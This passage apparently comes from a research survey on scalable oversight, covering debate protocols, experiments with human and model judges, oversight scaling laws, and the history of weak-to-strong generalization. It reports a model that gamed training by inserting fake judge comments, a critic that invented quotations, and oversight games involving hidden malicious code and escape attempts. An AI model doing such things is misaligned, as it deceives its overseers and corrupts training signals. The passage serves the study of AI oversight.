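In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue against each other for different answers in front of a weaker judge, and training rewards the model the judge chooses.

Debate can also spare the judge from checking most of the parts. Suppose two models disagree about whether a change of 10,000 lines is sound. The model defending the change divides it into ten parts and claims that each is sound. The other names the part that contains the flaw, the first divides that part into ten, and so on. After four rounds they disagree about a single line, and the judge has to check only that line. This works only if the flaw is in one place. Debate relies on the opponent to find the right part and, more generally, on lies being easier to refute than to tell convincingly.

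That assumption fails if neither model can locate the flaw. Suppose a dishonest debater presents a 100-step argument that contains an error. Each step looks 99% likely to be correct, so the opponent can't tell which one is wrong. But if the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are correct is only 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

*Prover-estimator debate*, a 2025 protocol by Jonah Brown-Cohen and co-authors, lets the opponent give a probability for each step instead of naming the faulty one. The first debater must then pick a probability to dispute. The method works only for sufficiently stable problems, where small changes in those probabilities don't change the conclusion much. The 100-step argument is not stable, since lowering each step's probability from 100% to 99% makes a certain conclusion unlikely.

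*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) introduces a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Its guarantees are stronger because they hold in the worst case, not just on average, and each debater has a best strategy whatever the other does. The paper also proves that no protocol can do better without further assumptions about the human judgements that settle the debate. The outcome still depends heavily on those judgements, so if the engineer wrongly thinks the disputed line is safe, the wrong side wins.

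### What judges do with a debate

The experiments use short exchanges of free-form argument, which seldom narrow to one line. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't. They argued for two answers to a question about the story over three rounds, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. In a comparison called *consultancy*, a single model argued for one of the two answers, and that answer was wrong half the time.

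| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping those that another model predicted would convince the judge. The model judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. The debate result is encouraging because training debaters would also reward persuasion.

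But a judge who can't see the story may benefit mainly from the quotations. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested weaker model judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions where the judge could see everything the debaters could. Debate beat consultancy on every task. When no text was hidden from the judge, however, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. The engineer's case is similar to these tasks, because she can read all the code but doesn't understand it.

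Consultancy is also easy to beat when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. When Kenton and colleagues let the models choose which answer to defend, the judge believed a lone consultant as often when it chose wrongly as when it chose correctly. Adding an opposing debater made the judge much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting correct ones.

In more recent experiments, debate has helped human judges more than model judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, and about half of the judges began with a mistaken belief. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group, consultancy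 left accuracy almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

The 16-point rise overstates the benefit, because tossing a coin would have raised the first group's accuracy to 50%. Debate's advantage is about nine points when the two groups' final accuracies are compared. A weighted vote among several people did better, at 65.3%. With model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's appeared to fall, from 85.3% to 78.9%. Adding more model judges didn't help significantly. When similar models discussed a debate before deciding, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did.

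*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested how well models persuade people in conversation. When the listener was unsure, models were as persuasive arguing for false claims as for true ones. They were less persuasive arguing for false claims only when the listener was already confident of the truth. True claims also had a smaller advantage over false ones when the persuader was a model rather than a human. The listeners heard no opposing side, so the study did not test debate directly, but it suggests that an unsure judge has to rely on the opposing debater to expose a lie.

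*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that two expert models that have reached different answers look for the truth together, instead of arguing fixed sides, while a weaker judge consults them. The tests include only questions on which the experts disagreed at first, and the method has no disagreement to resolve when both models make the same mistake.

### Training with a critic

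Debate is meant to be used in training, where the models can learn what the judge gets wrong. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate training on mathematics problems. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model wrote solutions, and a weaker model, Flash Lite, judged them without an answer key. In the debate version, the Flash model also played a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

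Without the critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The model learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly every solution contained them. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. A company without ground truth can't tell when to stop training, so this stability matters more than a higher peak.

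Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it and 77.3% with training on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues describe this as recovering 45% of the gap, but they measure the gap from training without a critic. PGR is usually measured from the judge's own accuracy, which was 66.7%. By that definition, PGR is 0.76 with the critic and 0.56 without it.

In early trials, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques that impressed the judge, so the researchers limited it to 150 words or fewer. They think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. Instructions had little effect. A critic told to confirm correct solutions still learned to nitpick because nitpicking was rewarded, and the same incentives made the model abandon an instruction to give wrong answers. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations,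 but letting the first model reply helped keep the judge accurate.

Researchers can detect all this in mathematics because they have an answer key, but they have none for work that nobody can check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. The survey of engineers showed that model-written code review is common, but a reviewing agent is not trained as an opponent.

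### How oversight changes as models improve

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the contest between supervisor and model changes with ability. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the model's rating in a game is D points above the supervisor's, the supervisor wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

A supervisor 400 points behind therefore wins one time in eleven. For each of four games, Engels and colleagues estimated how a model's rating in each role depends on its general ability. In debate, better judges did better, while better debaters gained nothing over the judge. In a game where one model hides malicious behaviour in a program and another looks for it, ability helped the attacker more than the defender. (The stronger attackers didn't hide it better, but they more often produced an attack that worked.)

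They also studied *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step has to succeed. Suppose the final model is 800 points more capable than the first supervisor, and the game gives a supervisor a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. If ability counts equally in both roles, the formula gives:

| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
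|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are easier, but more of them have to succeed. Without the 400-point advantage, a single step would be best and would have a 1% chance of success.

With a general gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, the estimated success rates in the four games were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% for finding malicious code and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt. Debate had the highest rate, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, though training could pass a blind spot from the first supervisor to each later one.

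### Using debate to produce training labels

Better supervision can be combined with weak-to-strong training. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), a weak model read the final arguments of two debaters and labelled the items for a strong student. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025), by the team that later developed the selective method, also trained the weak models to use debates. Two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model argued about each answer. Four 7-billion-parameter models learned from transcripts of these debates and ground-truth labels, then labelled new items. The 14-billion-parameter student trained on the average of their labels.

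| Dataset | Weak supervisor without debate | Student, ordinary training | Student, debate labels | Student, ground truth | PGR, ordinary and debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 0.44, 0.76 |
| BoolQ | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 0.51, 0.69 |
| CosmosQA | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 0.30, 0.57 |
| AnthropicHH | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 0.35, 0.70 |

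The rises in PGR are large because the gaps are small. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point at most. On AnthropicHH, a set of human preferences, even the student trained on ground truth did barely better than chance, so a PGR of 0.70 there means little. With a single weak model, debate transcripts raised the student's accuracy by no more than 0.2 points on any dataset. Most of the gain appeared only when Lang and colleagues averaged four weak models that had each been given different debates.

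*Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Li et al., 2025) combines the two approaches without a debate. The strong model builds a small decision tree for each item, and the weak model uses the tree's most informative parts to choose a label.

In both designs, some of the strong model's knowledge enters the labels that it or a similar model then learns from. The weak model must decide which of the strong model's arguments to accept, and Lang and colleagues trained their weak models to do this using ground-truth labels. The engineer's company could similarly train its reviewers on debates about changes it had already audited. The reviewers could then learn to recognise a sound argument about password storage, if the audits included such changes and one of the debaters raised the problem.

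## Whether researchers on noisy labels and crowds took up the problem themselves

Safety researchers proposed debate and most of the other methods for helping supervisors, while most of the older methods came from people who wanted cheaper or cleaner labels. If that motive is enough to make people study how a weak supervisor can train a strong student, the engineer's company can expect help from a large research field whether or not anyone worries about superhuman AI. If it isn't, the parts of her problem that wouldn't save anyone money on labels if solved may go unstudied until someone has another reason to work on them. Burns and colleagues published their paper in December 2023, so one can compare the research done before and after that date.

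### Before December 2023

Researchers had known for years that a student can outperform its teacher. Lang and colleagues, the team with David Sontag that explained the effect through neighbouring items, trace the observation back to at least a 2006 paper on compressing models. Shin and colleagues trace the broader idea to a 1965 paper on self-training, in which a model learns from its own guesses about unlabelled items.

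Much of the later evidence comes from *knowledge distillation*, where a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. In *born-again networks* (2018), Tommaso Furlanello and co-authors gave each student the same architecture as its teacher, and the students were more accurate than their teachers. In *Noisy Student* (2020), Qizhe Xie and co-authors had an image classifier label a large set of photographs, then trained an equal or larger network on those labels and correct ones. Li Yuan and co-authors reported in 2019 that even a poorly trained teacher could improve a more accurate student.

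The students in all of this work also saw ground truth, which makes their success much less surprising. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) gives a recent example from particle physics. One teacher performed worse than two of the student models did when trained without a teacher, yet it improved both. The paper attributes this to the student also learning from the correct labels, while the teacher's probabilities discourage overconfidence. A company whose only labels come from its reviewers can't count on those labels being correct.

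In *Strength from Weakness*, Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020) came close to the later experiments in one respect, by using a network's predictions as weak labels. They trained the network to 90% accuracy on photographs, and used its predictions because they wanted errors that depended on the item, as a human labeller's do. A second network learned features from many weak labels, and a final predictor then learned from a few correct ones. The number of weak labels grew with the square of the number of correct ones. At the rate they measured, ten times as many correct labels would cut the error by a factor of about nine, compared with three for training on correct labels alone. They compared their student with one that had no weak labels, so they did not examine whether it had surpassed the network that supplied the weak labels.

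In programmatic weak supervision, developers commonly fine-tuned a pretrained network on labels from crude rules, and this student did better than the rules that supervised it, without ground truth. Lang and colleagues consider this improvement the key to the field's success, but say its theorists had mostly studied how to combine the rules. A 2022 study had found that most ways of combining them were not significantly better than a majority vote once the final network was trained. Theorists of self-training had come closer to explaining the improvement. Since 2020, they had proved that a student can correct its labels under certain assumptions about the data, including an early version of the expansion condition.

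In October 2023, two months before Burns and colleagues' paper, *LLMaAA* asked why students can outperform their teachers. Its students were small models trained on a large language model's labels. It gave the usual explanation for random errors, that a flexible enough student can average them out. The paper acknowledged that a language model can be set to give the same answer every time, but argued that its errors are still random across items. Seven months later, Lang and colleagues rejected that description of a model's errors.

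| Work | Student compared with its supervisor | Did the student train on ground truth? | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born-again networks | Equally capable | Yes | More accuracy from the same architecture |
| Noisy Student | As capable or more so | Yes | Better image classification |
| Robinson and colleagues | Not compared | Yes, on a few correct labels | Less need for expensive labels |
| Programmatic weak supervision | Often far more capable than the rules | Usually not | Cheap training data |
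| *LLMaAA* | A smaller model | Not for the labels in question | Replacing human labellers |
| Burns and colleagues | Far more capable | No | Supervising superhuman models |

The researchers' aims probably explain much of this pattern. People who want to save money on labels can usually afford a few correct ones, and it would be wasteful not to use them. They also have little reason to train a strong model on a much weaker model's labels if the strong model could do the labelling itself. Crude rules are an exception because labelling with them costs almost nothing. People worried about superhuman models have to study weak supervisors without ground truth, because no better supervisor will exist.

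### Who wrote the follow-ups

Three teams published theories of weak-to-strong generalization in May 2024, five months after the experiments. Lang and Sontag had already worked on weak supervision. In 2022 they published one paper on improving language models by having two models label data for each other and another, with Vijayaraghavan, on choosing which weak labels to train on. Their 2024 paper presents the subject as learning from cheap, incomplete and possibly incorrect labels, and is not motivated by superhuman models. It cites ten works on training with a language model's labels, and all but Burns and colleagues' appeared before December 2023.

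The other two teams start from the safety problem. Charikar and colleagues, theorists at Stanford and Microsoft, ask whether weak supervisors such as humans can direct near-superhuman models. They call the 2023 result "somewhat surprising". Somerstep and colleagues, mostly statisticians at the University of Michigan, begin by worrying that human feedback might limit a model to human ability.

Wu and Sahai followed in October 2024 with *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*. They credit Burns and colleagues with introducing the framework and say that its motivation is the alignment of increasingly capable models. They used tools from their own earlier work on benign overfitting. They prove that, in a simplified setting, a student trained on enough labels that are barely better than guesses can become almost perfect, even though the student could represent its supervisor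 exactly.

Shin and colleagues, who published in December 2024, had a longer connection with the older field. Frederic Sala, a co-author, had helped develop the 2020 weak-supervision method whose guarantee Lang and colleagues found too loose to explain why students improve. Shin and colleagues give two motives, learning from less data and aligning superhuman systems. They test their theory in both fields, using small language models as supervisors in one set of experiments and the Snorkel system for combining rules in the other.

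The clearest case of noisy-label researchers applying an old tool to the new problem is the use of complementary labels, which rule out one answer instead of giving the right one. Takashi Ishida, Masashi Sugiyama and co-authors introduced these labels in 2017, when their appeal was that ruling out one answer takes less work than finding the right one. In October 2025, Ishida and Sugiyama, with Ren Yin, proposed using them where no expert can find the right answer. Yin and colleagues point out that their formula for a model's accuracy is a special case of a result from 2019.

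Some later theorists give no safety motive and treat weak-to-strong generalization as an ordinary topic in learning theory. In the abstract of *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) describe the effect as "widely observed" and say its mechanisms remain poorly understood. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) covers it as one case in a general analysis of how knowledge passes between linear models.

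Two of the follow-ups, by Shin and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues, also based their experiments on EleutherAI's public version of the 2023 language tests. Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models on 15 of the original tasks. OpenAI encouraged such work with money as well as code. Burns and colleagues announced $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman AI and said they especially wanted to fund work on weak-to-strong generalization. Lang and colleagues and Wu and Sahai both acknowledge superalignment grants from OpenAI. Shin and colleagues thank the US National Science Foundation, the US defence research agency DARPA and a Wisconsin research foundation.

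Citation counts provide little useful evidence. ICML 2024, one of the main machine learning conferences, selected the experiments for a talk, so the wider field certainly noticed them. But a university listing for Somerstep and colleagues shows only two citations in the Scopus database, with no date for the count. Even a complete count for every paper would not show how much of the attention came from people who had already studied noisy labels or crowds.

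### The parts they chose

The four teams with relevant earlier work all chose problems about labels. Lang and Sontag, Shin and Sala, and Wu and Sahai studied how a student learns from a weak supervisor, while Ishida and Sugiyama studied how to measure a model's accuracy with partial labels. Sala and Christopher Ré, a co-author of the original data programming paper, also helped build Weaver, the system that combines weak verifiers.

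None of the four papers studies debate, supervisors who report strategically, or ways to find out what a model knows but doesn't say. Yin and colleagues mention debate as a separate line of work that theirs complements. Of the early theorists, Charikar and colleagues come closest to the last topic. They suggest in a footnote that the supervisors a student disagrees with most may be the best at bringing out what it already knows, and cite the report with the diamond in the vault.

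Four teams are too few to estimate how the whole field divided its effort, and they are on this list partly because they wrote about labels. Still, their choice makes sense, because their methods were made for a fixed set of items with wrong labels, whereas in debate the judge's errors depend on what the models do. Economists had studied strategic reporting for years, but only by people until safety-motivated work such as Qiu and colleagues' turned to language models.

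### Two readings of the dates

On one reading, researchers in the older fields would soon have arrived at weak-to-strong generalization anyway. They already knew that students could surpass their supervisors and had much of the mathematics to explain it. Language models were also becoming common labellers, so somebody was bound to ask why students did better than the models that taught them, as they did in *LLMaAA*. Lang and colleagues' paper would need few changes if the safety literature didn't exist.

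On the other reading, a paper motivated by safety supplied the question and the benchmark. Researchers had had the ingredients for years, but the earlier experiments had not trained a range of pretrained students on labels from much weaker models, with no ground truth, and then measured how much of the gap each student closed. After Burns and colleagues did this, theorists from several fields adopted their name for the effect and tried to explain it. A benchmark can also show that old methods are useful. When Claude agents searched for ways to raise the PGR in 2026, one of their better methods closely resembled Dawid and Skene's.

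The five-month gap before the first theories fits both readings. The researchers could hardly have worked so fast without suitable tools, but they had not used those tools on this problem until someone else drew attention to it. The order of events doesn't prove that the 2023 paper caused the later ones. Powerful language models became available to many researchers at about the same time and could have prompted both the safety experiments and the work on cheap labels.

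Stated motives are weak evidence too, since authors may choose an opening to suit a fashionable subject or a funder. In this small group, though, the framing didn't always match the funding. Lang and colleagues had an OpenAI grant but wrote about cheap labels, while Shin and colleagues named no safety funder but wrote partly about superhuman systems.

The two communities overlapped somewhat. Pavel Izmailov, a lead author on the 2023 paper, had already co-written a 2021 study of distillation. It found that students often fail to match their teachers even when they have the capacity to, an effect that Lang and colleagues consider critical to weak-to-strong generalization. According to the speaker notes for OpenAI's *Virtual Event* on the subject, he finished a doctorate in computer science at New York University in 2023 and worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team. Concern about safety didn't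 quickly lead to the experiment on its own either. Researchers had proposed debate and iterated amplification in 2018, and Burns and colleagues say that most earlier work on alignment either was limited to theory and toy problems or had people supervise the models that existed at the time.

Each reading fits part of the evidence. The older fields would probably soon have explained why students can outperform cheap labels, because knowing this saves money. The safety motive probably brought forward the experiments with very weak supervisors and no ground truth, perhaps by several years. The older fields had a less obvious reason to study items that nobody can ever check. A company that buys labels to save money can always buy a few good ones to test its method, so it has little use for a method that does without them.
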